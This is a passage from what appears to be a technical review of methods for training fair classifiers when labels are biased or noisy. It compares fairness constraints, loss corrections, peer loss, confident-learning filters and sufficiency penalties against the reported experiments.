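| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |

Blum and Stangl show that the learner need only compare these three rules. They can turn any other pair of rules that meets the constraint into one that lies between h* and one of the two extremes, without adding recorded errors. The number of recorded errors changes linearly between h* and each extreme, so it is lowest at one of those endpoints.

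When the only fault is label errors, their condition for h* to win simplifies to

1 − 2δ > 2ρ(1 − δ)ε⁺(B),

where ρ is B's share of the population. In the example it holds as long as B makes up less than about 94% of the population. If B is at most a third of the population and δ is below a quarter, it holds however many of B's positives are mislabelled, short of all of them. If the condition fails, rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors than h*, and the learner does that.

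Equalised odds doesn't work here because it rules out h* itself, whose measured false positive rate is 0.20 in A and 0.37 in B. Reweighting does work. A learner can count each recorded positive in B 7/3 times, which gives B the same ratio of positives to negatives as A. Positives then outweigh negatives by 560 to 260 among the people h* accepts in B, and negatives outweigh positives by 440 to 140 among those it rejects.

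But reweighting can fail if people are also missing from the data, a case the full theorem covers. Suppose B has 200 ideal positives and 600 ideal negatives, half the positives are labeled negative, and 400 of the negatives never enter the data. That leaves 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. The share of positives is still one quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. Equal opportunity still recovers h* in this case if A is large enough.

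Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but too broadly. When people are missing, h* may accept different shares of the two groups in the data, and the constraint then excludes it. With label errors alone, h* accepts half of each group regardless of the recorded labels. All three rules in the table satisfy demographic parity, and h* again has the fewest recorded errors. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a condition for recovery under demographic parity that reduces to the inequality above when nobody is missing.

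### What happens to borderline cases

Exact recovery requires a clear gap between the people h* accepts and those it rejects. Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption that everyone has the same chance δ of being an exception, but each person's chance must still be below some limit under one half.

The earlier example in which people's chances of being an ideal positive are spread evenly between 0 and 1 breaks this rule. Without a constraint, the learner there required a 50% chance from members of A and 83% from members of B. Equal opportunity and demographic parity each force the two groups to share a cut-off c, because the chances have the same spread in both. Accepting one more person at the cut-off changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2c − 1 in A and, according to the records, by 1.2c − 1 in B. With groups of equal size, the best cut-off makes the two sum to zero:

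(2c − 1) + (1.2c − 1) = 0, so c = 0.625.

The constraint raises B's accuracy against the ideal labels from 64% to 73% but lowers A's from 75% to 73%. The classifier becomes more accurate overall, but part of the bias remains. For such data, Sharma and Deshpande propose a classifier that may decline to make a prediction for a small share of people.

### Weights that stand in for the ideal labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the ideal labels, or at least each person's chance of having a positive one. They imagine a labeller who means to be accurate but is biased against a group, and assume the recorded labels are as close to the ideal ones as that bias allows.

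They write a fairness condition as a function c(x, v) of a person's features and a label v, whose average is zero when the labels are fair. For demographic parity the average is the group's share of positives minus the overall share. The ideal labels have an average of zero and the recorded labels have some other, unknown average. Of all the ways of labelling people that produce this second average, Jiang and Nachum assume that the recorded one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one. (This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The solution to this kind of problem has a known exponential form:

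P(ỹ = v | x) is proportional to P(y = v | x) · exp(−λ·c(x, v)).

The number λ depends on the amount of bias, and each fairness condition has its own λ. Under demographic parity, c(x, 0) is zero and c(x, 1) depends only on the group, so under the formula the bias multiplies each person's odds of a positive label, r/(1 − r), by a constant for their group.

Multiplying the odds in each group by the required factor, W, undoes this. Each recorded positive in the group gets a weight of W/(1 + W), and each recorded negative gets a weight of 1/(1 + W). Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on ideal labels for a population with a somewhat different mix of people. With the right λ, enough data and a flexible enough model, the different mix doesn't matter, and the result approaches the true probabilities.

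The value of λ isn't known in advance, so the algorithm finds it by trial. It first trains a classifier with equal weights and measures how far each listed group's share of positive predictions is above or below the overall share. It raises λ for a group with too few positive predictions and lowers it for one with too many, in proportion to the gap. It then sets W = exp(λ) for each group (multiplying the values for a person in several groups), recalculates the weights, trains again and repeats. For equal opportunity, it compares true positive rates instead. The labels never change, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage, since a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

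Their clearest test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and required the classifier to predict a 2 for 10% of images. Measured on correct labels, accuracy was 88.2% with no correction, 94.1% with an ordinary constraint and 96.2% with the weights. A classifier trained on correct labels reached 97.9%. These results are impressive, but the 10% target was the true share of 2s, which someone with only biased labels would have to guess.

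On five standard fairness data sets, the weights gave the smallest violation of demographic parity of all the methods tested. The error rate against the recorded labels often rose. The largest rise, from 11.6% to 30.1%, was on Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which communities have high crime rates. Much of that increase may be harmless if the labels are badly biased, but otherwise it is a large loss of accuracy. The data sets contain no ideal labels that could be used to check which is the case.

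The exponential form also describes a different kind of error from group-dependent noise. Suppose again that 40% of B's ideal positives carry a negative label. The odds of a positive record are then 0.43 times the ideal odds for someone with a 50% chance of being an ideal positive, but 0.13 times the ideal odds for someone with a 90% chance, so no single factor can correct both. Group-dependent noise also mislabels people who are certain to be ideal positives as often as it mislabels any other ideal positive, which Jiang and Nachum's labeller never does.

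The weights can still help under group-dependent noise. In the example with evenly spread chances, W = 7/3 moves B's cut-off from 83% to exactly 50%, although someone in B with a 90% chance gets a score of only 73%. The loop reaches this factor if the designer lists only B. If the designer lists both groups, as Jiang and Nachum do for race and for sex in COMPAS, the loop lowers the odds in A as fast as it raises them in B, and both cut-offs settle at 62.5%, the same as under the constraint.

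Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at a symposium held during the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), assumes that label noise depends on the group but does not assume a particular noise process. The minimax method chooses the classifier that does best in the worst case over the ideal distributions that could lie behind the data. Liou shows that this is equivalent to minimising a corrected risk, the error rate on the recorded labels minus a term with an explicit formula, so training needs only the biased data. In tests on partly simulated data, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution over unconstrained training. Like Wick and colleagues in their simulations, Liou treats accuracy on the recorded labels as the wrong target.

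### Harm to the group with correct labels

Wang and colleagues argue that a fairness constraint applied to faulty labels can harm people whose own labels are correct. In their first example, group A has 100 members, group B has 400, and half of each group should be labeled positive. A's labels are all correct, but 70% of the members of B who should be labeled negative are labeled positive. The classifier they call the best with equal true positive rates has a measured rate of 50% in both groups and classifies only half of A correctly.

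Accepting everyone also equalises the measured TPRs, at 100%, and makes fewer recorded errors (110 instead of 250). This rule also misclassifies half of A, but a learner with no fairness constraint would choose it too if it had to use one rule for both groups, because most recorded labels are positive for every combination of features. In this example, A is harmed by sharing a rule with a mislabelled group, and the constraint adds no further harm. With a separate rule for each group, the learner could classify A perfectly and accept all of B, and both TPRs would be 100%.

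Their Theorem 1 is a better argument. It concerns two groups that are identical except that B's labels flip at a uniform rate, and it states that a classifier with equal measured TPRs must be useless, with TPR = FPR. The printed proof takes the same false step as Lemma 1, but the result holds under the standard noise model if one rule serves both groups. The true rates are then the same in A and B. The measured TPR is TPR in A and (1 − α)TPR + α·FPR in B, so equality requires

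α(TPR − FPR) = 0.

Since uniform noise makes α greater than zero, TPR must equal FPR. Allowing a small gap between the measured TPRs doesn't help much. If α = 0.3 and the designer tolerates a gap of 2 points, the true TPR and FPR can differ by at most 7 points.

Wang and colleagues then tested the effect on Adult, the income data set. They flipped 30% of women's labels, left men's alone, and trained one classifier freely and another with equal TPRs:

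| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPR | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constrained classifier predicts a positive for nearly everyone. The figures imply that about 89% of the women are positives, so predicting a positive for every woman would have been slightly more accurate.

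This is a real loss, but the constraint probably did not make it necessary. With 89% positives, uniform flips of 30% make only about 5% of women's recorded positives wrong. By the formula for the measured TPR, the gap on flipped labels would be about 2.5 points for the unconstrained classifier and 2.7 points, in the other direction, for the constrained one. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy a lot without narrowing the gap it was meant to narrow. In another test with the same noise, Wang and colleagues imposed equalised odds, a stricter constraint that includes equal TPRs. Overall accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 83.8% after training on the original labels. A learner constrained only to equal TPRs should have done about as well, so the training procedure may have settled on a poor solution.

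### Why the conclusions differ

The disagreement comes largely from the direction of the errors. In Blum and Stangl's model, the only labelling errors are missed positives in group B, so α = 0, the measured TPR equals the true TPR, and equal opportunity on the recorded labels is the same condition as equal opportunity on the ideal labels. This equivalence fails once some ideal negatives are labelled positive.

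Suppose instead that B's labels in the running example flip at a uniform rate of 0.3, and that each group may have its own rule. A learner with no constraint now finds h* in both groups, because 310 of the 500 people h* accepts in B have positive labels and 310 of the 500 it rejects have negative ones. But the measured TPR is 0.80 in A and 0.62 in B. The way to equalise them with the least loss of measured accuracy is to accept about 237 more people in B, four fifths of whom are ideal negatives. A's accuracy stays at 80%, and B's drops to 66%. Separate rules thus protect A from the harm in Theorem 1, but the constraint now hurts B, the group with the faulty labels.

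Demographic parity would not have changed h*, because h* accepts half of each group and the check does not use the labels. This makes it the safer constraint when the direction of the errors is unknown, provided that ideal positives are equally common in both groups. We cannot tell from the records alone whether they are. If B has fewer ideal positives, forcing parity creates errors, as it did on the COMPAS data with unequal rates until Wick and colleagues had added enough bias.

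## The view that error rates should be estimated and the training loss corrected

A designer who knows each group's flip rates can correct the loss, the penalty that a learner computes for each training example and tries to minimize on average. Averaged over the labels a person might have on record, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on that person's ideal label. The learner can therefore train on the faulty records as they are and, with enough data, end up close to the classifier that correct labels would have produced. The designer doesn't have to assume, as with a parity constraint, that ideal positives are equally common in both groups.

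### A loss that is right on average

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived such a loss for flip rates that differ between positives and negatives, and Wang and colleagues gave each group its own rates. Write ℓ(ŷ, v) for the ordinary loss of a prediction ŷ against a label v. The corrected loss, or surrogate loss, is

ℓ̃(ŷ, 1) = [(1 − ε⁻)ℓ(ŷ, 1) − ε⁺ℓ(ŷ, 0)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)
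ℓ̃(ŷ, 0) = [(1 − ε⁺)ℓ(ŷ, 0) − ε⁻ℓ(ŷ, 1)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

with the flip rates of the person's group. In group B of the running example, ε⁺ = 0.4 and ε⁻ = 0. Let the ordinary loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and take one ideal positive from B:

| Prediction | Loss if recorded positive (60% chance) | Loss if recorded negative (40% chance) | Average | Loss on the ideal label |
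|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | −0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree because an ideal negative in B always has a negative record, and the surrogate loss equals the ordinary loss for negative records in B.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. In the table, a correct prediction has a corrected loss of −0.67 if the person's label was recorded correctly and 1 if it was not. The negative losses offset the positive ones.

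Natarajan and colleagues also show that simple weights can correct for the label errors. A mistake on a recorded positive gets the weight (1 + ε⁺ − ε⁻)/2, and a mistake on a recorded negative gets (1 − ε⁺ + ε⁻)/2. For B these are 0.7 and 0.3, a ratio of 7/3. Reweighting gave the same factor earlier only because the groups' ideal labels were alike, whereas the flip rates give the right factor however common ideal positives are.

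### The price in variance

The surrogate loss is right on average, but for any one person it can be far off. With an ordinary loss of 0 or 1, its two possible values for a person differ by 1/(1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻), so its variance for an ideal positive is

ε⁺(1 − ε⁺) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)².

This is 0.67 in B, but it would be about 25 if both flip rates were 0.45. The average loss over 500 such people would then have a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 4 points in B.

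Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound that contains the same divisor. One of its terms is proportional to 1/(1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻) and usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. When the flip rates add up to 0.9, making that term as small as it would be with correct labels therefore takes roughly 100 times as much data.

### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) proposes a loss that needs less information. The idea comes from peer prediction, a family of schemes for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. For each training example, the learner computes the ordinary loss against the recorded label. It then picks two other people at random and subtracts the loss between the prediction for one and the recorded label of the other. A classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone gains nothing, because the two terms cancel on average.

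This changes which classifier the learner selects in group B. A learner that minimises recorded errors rejects everyone there, because that disagrees with 30% of the records, while the good classifier h* disagrees with 32%. On randomly mismatched pairs, rejecting everyone still disagrees 30% of the time, but h* disagrees 50% of the time. The peer loss is therefore 0 for rejecting everyone and −0.18 for h*, so a learner that minimises peer loss selects h*.

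With ideal labels, its peer loss would be 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. Liu and Guo prove that label errors multiply the average peer loss by 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻, here 0.6, and have no other effect on it. Within one group this factor is the same for every classifier, so a learner can find the best one without knowing the flip rates. If two groups share a classifier, though, B's mistakes count only 0.6 times as much as A's. Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing each person's peer loss by 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻ for their group. This group-weighted peer loss requires one number per group, whereas the surrogate loss requires two.

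One number is enough only if half of each group are ideal positives. Otherwise, minimising the peer loss minimises the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which isn't the same as minimising errors. Liu and Guo correct this by multiplying the subtracted term by

w = 1 − (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)(2p − 1) / (2q − 1),

where p is the share of ideal positives and q the share of recorded ones. The designer doesn't know p and can't work it out from q and 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻ alone. Both papers therefore choose w by trial on held-out data that still have faulty labels. For Adult, Wang and colleagues settled on 0.3.

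In Liu and Guo's own tests, the peer loss often did better than the surrogate loss, even though they gave the surrogate loss the true flip rates. With 40% of labels flipped in the Splice data set, an ordinary neural network reached 60% accuracy, compared with 76% using the surrogate loss and 82% using the peer loss. On a diabetes data set with the same noise and unbalanced classes, the surrogate loss did better, with 69% accuracy compared with 65% for the peer loss.

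### Estimating the flip rates

Wang and colleagues estimate the flip rates by confident learning. They first train a classifier on the recorded labels to predict each person's probability of having a positive record. Within each group, they then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the people recorded in it. If a person's probability of a class reaches its threshold, they guess that this class is the person's correct label. They cross-tabulate these guesses with the recorded labels and rescale the counts to match the number of people with each recorded label, which gives an estimated transition matrix.

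If people's features completely reveal their ideal labels, this method gives the exact error rate in the running example. Each of B's ideal positives has a 60% probability of a positive record, and each of its ideal negatives has a 0% probability. The thresholds separate the two groups, so the count includes the 200 wrong labels and the estimate of ε⁺(B) is 0.4.

Features are rarely that informative. Suppose they only divide each group into two halves, with 80% ideal positives in one and 20% in the other. In B, the probabilities of a positive record are then 48% and 12%. The method counts everyone in the upper half as an ideal positive and everyone in the lower half as an ideal negative. Of the 500 people in the upper half, 260 have negative records, so the estimate of ε⁺(B) is 0.52. The estimate of ε⁻(B) is 0.12, though the true rate is zero. In A, where every label is correct, both estimates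 are 0.2. Confident learning here counts people whom the features fail to predict as people with wrong labels.

However, the estimates still give the correct ratio of 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻ between the groups. The estimated values are 0.36 in B and 0.60 in A, and the true values are 0.6 and 1, so the ratio is 0.6 in both cases. The group weights in the peer loss depend only on this ratio, which may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found the peer loss more stable than the surrogate loss when they used estimated rates.

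Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, instead use upper bounds on the flip rates. Everyone's chance of a positive record is at least ε⁻, and everyone's chance of a negative record is at least ε⁺, so the lowest such chances in a group are upper bounds on its flip rates. A bound is exact if the group includes an anchor point, a person whose features make the ideal label certain. The example with two halves has no anchor points, and the bounds for B are again 0.52 and 0.12. Liu and Tao expect real classification problems to reach the bound easily. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the observed data alone do not in general determine the flip rates.

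Errors in the estimates matter most when the flip rates are high. Wang and colleagues prove that using estimated rates raises the average surrogate loss by at most 4τ times the largest possible ordinary loss, if estimated ratios such as ε⁺/(1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻) are within τ of their true values. Suppose the true rates are ε⁺ = 0.55 and ε⁻ = 0.35, as for men in one of their tests, and the estimates are 0.53 and 0.33. The ratio then falls from 5.5 to 3.8, which is a large enough error to make the guarantee useless.

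### Corrected training on five prediction tasks

The tests in which Wang and colleagues flipped training labels and left the test labels alone also included both corrections. For Adult, German credit and law school data, the flip rates added up to 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. The classifiers were logistic regressions under an equalised-odds constraint. Each cell gives the largest gap in TPR or FPR between groups, followed by accuracy, both in percent and averaged over five runs:

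| Task | No correction | Surrogate loss, true rates | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, true rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.5 / 81.2 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.2 / 77.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| COMPAS, rearrest, 2 groups | 3.0 / 60.7 | 0.5 / 61.7 | 0.4 / 62.3 | 1.8 / 63.8 | 1.1 / 65.3 |
| COMPAS, rearrest, 4 groups | 12.9 / 53.7 | 0.9 / 65.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 60.3 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
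| COMPAS, violent rearrest, 4 groups | 7.2 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 53.1 | 7.8 / 55.4 | 2.1 / 55.6 | 0.7 / 52.7 |
| German credit | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.8 / 68.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 0.0 / 70.0 | 1.6 / 70.5 |
| Law school | 2.7 / 90.2 | 0.4 / 90.3 | 2.0 / 89.9 | 0.0 / 90.3 | 0.6 / 90.3 |

With the true rates, the surrogate loss reduced the gap on both Adult and rearrest with four groups, and raised accuracy by 5 points on Adult and 12 on rearrest. On German credit it made the gap four times as large. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the data set has only 1,000 people. The flip rates must have made the problem much worse, because the surrogate loss divides the men's losses by 0.1.

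A useless classifier can easily have a small gap, and some of these may be close to useless. Liu and Guo list 700 negatives among the 1,000 people in the German data, so predicting a negative for everyone would give an accuracy of about 70% and no gap. The peer loss with true rates gave the same result. In Adult, about 76% of people are in the lower income class, so with estimated rates neither correction was more accurate than predicting that class for everyone.

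Wang and colleagues flipped only women's labels in Adult, at a uniform rate. The surrogate loss reduced the gap when the rate was high but not when it was low. At a 10% rate, the gap rose from 3.9% to 5.2%, and at 40% it fell from 5.1% to 1.1%. The peer loss reduced the gap at every rate they tried.

Wang and colleagues also applied both corrections, using estimated error rates, to data in which they had not flipped any labels. On Adult, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the surrogate loss and 81.2% with the peer loss, while the gap rose from 0.5% to between 3.5% and 3.8%. This is the sort of harm to expect if confident learning finds errors that aren't there. On the rearrest data, the gap fell from 4.5% to 2.9% with one correction and 1.9% with the other, and they suggest that arrest labels may contain more human bias. But they measured these gaps against the recorded arrests, so the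 smaller gaps are not evidence that the predictions are fairer on the ideal labels.

Both methods correct the fairness constraint as well as the loss, but the corrected constraints depend on Lemma 1, which is faulty. The measured improvements are real, since the test labels were the original ones. However, the paper's theory doesn't explain these improvements, and a valid constraint might have produced larger ones.

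### Why scores that fit the records mislead

Designers of risk scores often care more about group sufficiency than about equalised odds, and ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between the chance of a positive label given the score and the chance given both the score and the group. A score's excess loss is its average loss minus that of the best possible score, which uses the features and the group. For squared loss, they prove that the sufficiency gap is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. A score that predicts its labels almost as well as possible is therefore nearly sufficient, even without a fairness constraint.

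Under label bias, those labels are the wrong ones. In the audit example, 30% of people with a given score had a positive recorded label in both groups, but the ideal label was positive for 30% in A and 50% in B. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi calculate such differences for any number of classes by inverting each group's transition matrix. They split the sufficiency gap on the ideal labels into one part due to differences between the groups' recorded labels at the same score and another due to differences between their matrices. Enforcing sufficiency on the recorded labels removes only the first part. The second disappears if the matrices are the same or if their differences cancel out at the scores people receive. In the example, they cancel out only at a score where nobody has a positive recorded label.

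The printed formula isn't exact. It compares each group with the whole population, using the average of the groups' matrices for the population. That is valid if the score is independent of the group given the ideal label, but the theorem's assumptions don't ensure this. Suppose equal numbers of people in A and B have the score just described. Together, 40% of them are ideal positives, so each group is 10 points from the overall figure. The average matrix instead gives 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, which makes the gaps 7.5 and 12.5 points. The main conclusion is unaffected, because each group's own matrix is enough to prove it.

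### Penalising what the group adds to the score

To correct training, Zhang and colleagues use the conditional mutual information I(y; a | s), which measures how much the group still reveals about the ideal label once the score is known. It is zero exactly when the score is sufficient. They prove that

sufficiency gap ≤ (√2/K)·√I(y; a | s),

where K is the number of classes and the information is in natural units, or nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For the people in the last example, I(y; a | s) is 0.021 nats. The bound is then 10.2 points, just above the true gap of 10.

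The conditional mutual information is the difference between two entropies, H(y | s) − H(y | s, a). Estimating them requires the probability of each ideal label given the score alone and given both the score and the group. Two models, each a single linear layer, learn these probabilities during training. The algorithm fits them without ideal labels by using forward correction. It multiplies their predictions by the transition matrix of the person's group to get predictions of the recorded label, then compares these with the records. The algorithm applies backward correction to the entropies, using the inverse matrix as the surrogate loss does.

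Each training step takes a small batch of people and computes their scores. The algorithm holds the classifier fixed while it updates the two small models, between one and eight times. It then computes

prediction loss + λ·(estimate of I(y; a | s))

and updates the classifier once to reduce this sum. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Corrected entropies can be negative or impossibly large, so the algorithm cuts them off at zero and at log K. The finished classifier doesn't need to know a person's group.

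The prediction loss can be any loss, including the peer loss or a corrected loss. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising the sufficiency gap directly, using their formula with the average matrix.

### Results when the matrices are known

They tested the penalties on eight data sets:

| Data set | Task | Examples | Classes | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 2 | Added |
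| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 18,337 | 2 | Added |
| Communities and Crime | Rate of violent crime | 1,994 | 5 | Added |
| Census income | Income bracket | 1,445,699 | 3 | Added |
| School grades | Passing an exam | 856 | 2 | Real |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 448,000 | 2 | Real |
| Clothing1M | Type of clothing in an image | 1,072,409 | 14 | Real |
| CIFAR-10 | Object in an image | 60,000 | 10 | Real |

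Where they added errors, they added them to one group only, at a rate of 40% for the law school data and 75% for the other datasets. The errors were either uniform or asymmetric. With asymmetric errors, each class could change into only one particular other class, and when there were two classes, only the positives changed. They combined the penalties with seven prediction losses and measured AUC and the sufficiency gap on correct test labels.

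When the matrices were known and the errors were asymmetric, the information penalty produced the lowest gap on all four data sets with added errors. On Adult, adding it to ordinary training reduced the gap from 2.9 to 1.6 points and left the AUC at 0.90. On the census data, adding it to forward correction reduced the gap from 3.8 to 1.9 points, with almost no change in AUC. The group-weighted peer loss, which aims at equalised odds, had a gap of 3.5 points on Adult, compared with 2.9 for ordinary training.

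On the law school data, the model with the lowest gap had an AUC of 0.26, far worse than chance. The model with the lowest gap under uniform errors had an AUC of 0.23. A score can satisfy sufficiency without being useful. Liu and colleagues point out that a score that gives everyone the average of their group is perfectly sufficient. Adding the penalty to ordinary training worked better on the same data, reducing the gap from 10.8 to 7.2 points and raising the AUC from 0.58 to 0.71.

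Penalising the gap directly was less effective than the information penalty. It gave the lowest gap in one of eight combinations of data set and error type, and the information penalty did so in the other seven. Zhang and colleagues blame numerical difficulties in training. The inexact formula may also have contributed, since only the direct penalty uses the average matrix.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the gap fell by up to 7.2%. The largest such drop, from 10.0 to 2.8 points, was on Adult with uniform errors, where the AUC also rose from 0.54 to 0.88. In that test 75% of women's labels were wrong, so the flip rates added up to 1.5. Knowing the matrix is especially valuable in this case, because it shows that women's labels must be read as their opposites.

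There was less to correct when the label errors were real. On the comments and both image data sets, the gap after ordinary training was already below 1 point, and the penalty changed it little. The gaps were larger on the school grades, and the penalty reduced them for all six losses tested, for example from 7.3 to 4.8 points. But a model trained on the correct labels also had a gap of 5.0 points, and with only 856 students the results varied considerably between runs.

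### Results without known matrices or correct labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated some tests with matrices estimated by confident learning. With 60% of women's labels flipped in Adult, ordinary training alone gave a gap of 9.3 points. Adding the penalty reduced the gap to 2.2 points with the true matrices and 6.1 with the estimated ones. With 80% flipped, switching from the true to the estimated matrices lowered the AUC of one of the best combinations from 0.89 to 0.57 and raised its gap from 2.1 to 8.2 points. Confident learning starts from a classifier trained on the recorded labels, so it cannot detect that most of a group's labels are wrong.

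Even these tests used some correct labels. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings, such as λ and the learning rate, to give the lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) on correctly labelled validation data. When they used the recorded labels for this choice instead, the results for Adult with uniform errors and known matrices got worse: the average AUC with the information penalty fell from 0.84 to 0.68, and the average gap rose from 5.3 to 9.1 points. Both hardly changed with asymmetric errors.

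They also tried choosing the model with the smallest gap according to their formula, which needs the matrices but no correct labels. This often kept the gap small but lowered AUC considerably. On the census data with uniform errors, the average AUC with the information penalty was 0.60, compared with 0.73 when they chose the model using correct labels.

The hardest test combined estimated matrices with selection on recorded labels, as a designer with only the biased data would have to do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their penalties still consistently reduce the gap, but their figures for asymmetric errors are mixed. The information penalty reduced the gap for six of the seven losses on Adult, but increased it for five on the census data and six on Communities and Crime.

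Their guarantee for estimated matrices does not cover this situation. It assumes that the designer estimates each matrix by counting how often people with each ideal label are given each recorded label, which requires a sample of people for whom both labels are known.

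## The view that suspect labels can be found and removed or changed one by one

A designer can correct the data instead of the loss by finding the labels that are probably wrong and deleting or flipping them. Any learning algorithm can then use the cleaned data, with no special loss or constraint. The designer also doesn't need an error rate that holds for everyone in a group, because a filter can delete the negative label of an obviously qualified member of B and keep the negative label of another member.

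The difficulty is deciding which labels are wrong. Most methods rely on the predictions of a classifier that has usually learned from the same records.

### Deleting labels that a classifier contradicts

Confident learning, which Wang and colleagues used to estimate flip rates, can also filter out suspect labels. It deletes a negative label if the person's predicted chance of a positive record is at least the average for people recorded as positive, and a positive label if that chance is at most the average for people recorded as negative. The designer then trains a new classifier on the remaining data.

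In the version of the running example where the features only divide each group into two halves, 80% of the upper half and 20% of the lower half are ideal positives. In B, the chances of a positive record are 48% and 12%, and the thresholds are 41% and 25%. The filter deletes 260 negative labels in the upper half, 160 of them wrong, and 60 positive labels in the lower half, all of them correct. Half of the deleted labels were correct, but the filter still helps. Everyone left in the upper half has a positive label, so the new classifier accepts that half, as h* does, whereas a classifier trained on the original records would reject it.

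This works because B has its own thresholds. If both groups shared thresholds, these would be 58% and 28%. B's upper half would fall between them, so the filter would keep the 160 wrong labels there but still delete the 60 correct positives in the lower half. The share of B's remaining ideal positives with a negative label would rise from 40% to 45%, whereas with separate thresholds it falls to 14%.

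In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) simulated 10,000 people and turned 40% of the minority's positive labels into negatives and 20% of the majority's negatives into positives, with 5% errors elsewhere. Ordinary confident learning left the minority with a higher rate of missed positives than deleting labels at random did. Training a separate model and setting separate thresholds for each group worked much better, but this method assumes that the noise depends on the group.

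Li and colleagues also tested their method on real errors in hate speech labels. The observed label came from a single question about whether a post was hate speech, and a more careful rating on eight dimensions served as the ideal label. For posts about young adults and posts about seniors, the separate filters found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with about the same precision.

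Even with separate thresholds, a low predicted probability does not always indicate an error. Suppose most people with a positive label have an unbroken work history, and one woman has a positive label after five years of caring for children. Her label may be correct, but the training data include few people like her, so the classifier gives it a low probability. Deleting her record removes one of the few examples that could have improved predictions for people like her.

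*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) adapts the filter to this problem. Its method trains one network for each group, truncates the thresholds so that labels from under-represented people are less likely to be dropped for low confidence, removes the labels it still flags, and retrains. The tests used simulated data, Adult, COMPAS, and law school and credit data. Labels were flipped at rates of 20% or 40%, either symmetrically or only against the protected group. The validation labels were biased too, as they would be in practice. The effect on demographic parity was mixed for COMPAS, whose original records are doubtful even though the test treats them as ideal.

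### Selecting examples with an outside predictor

*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a predictor that has not learned from the biased records. At each training step, the method draws 320 examples, scores them, and trains on the 32 with the highest scores.

The score comes from an earlier method, RHO-LOSS, which takes the current model's loss on an example and subtracts the loss of a second model trained on clean data. Examples score highly if the current model still gets them wrong but the clean model finds them easy. A wrong label usually has a high loss under both models, so its score stays low. Since clean data are what the designer lacks, Zhang and colleagues replace the second model with CLIP, a pretrained model that can classify images without training on the task (a zero-shot predictor):

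score = L(current model) − α·L(CLIP).

Suppose the current model gives the recorded label of each of two photographs a probability of 50%, while CLIP gives the first label 90% and the second 10%. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.64 and −0.46, so the method ranks the first photograph higher.

CLIP may be biased too, so the method adds a term, based on the peer loss, that compares CLIP's prediction for a person with the labels of the other group. This term can change which people the method selects, but it can't help decide whether a person's label is right, because it doesn't use that label. The last step drops or repeats selected examples until group and label are roughly independent.

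The final formula in the paper does not follow from this reasoning. It adds the peer-corrected CLIP loss to the score instead of using it to replace the CLIP loss already there, so the CLIP loss ends up with a positive weight of 1 − α. If the peer term is ignored, the second photograph would score 1.84 and the first 0.75, so the method would prefer labels that CLIP contradicts. The reported selections contain fewer wrong labels than random selections, so the experiments may have used the intended sign.

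The main test was to detect heavy make-up in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, with sex as the group and symmetric label errors:

| Method | Accuracy, 20% errors | Parity gap, 20% errors | Accuracy, 40% errors | Parity gap, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 62.2% | 60 points | 61.6% | 61 points |
| Random selection | 82.0% | 29 points | 81.0% | 31 points |
| RHO-LOSS | 80.5% | 22 points | 79.7% | 28 points |
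| Full method | 86.5% | 21 points | 85.2% | 20 points |

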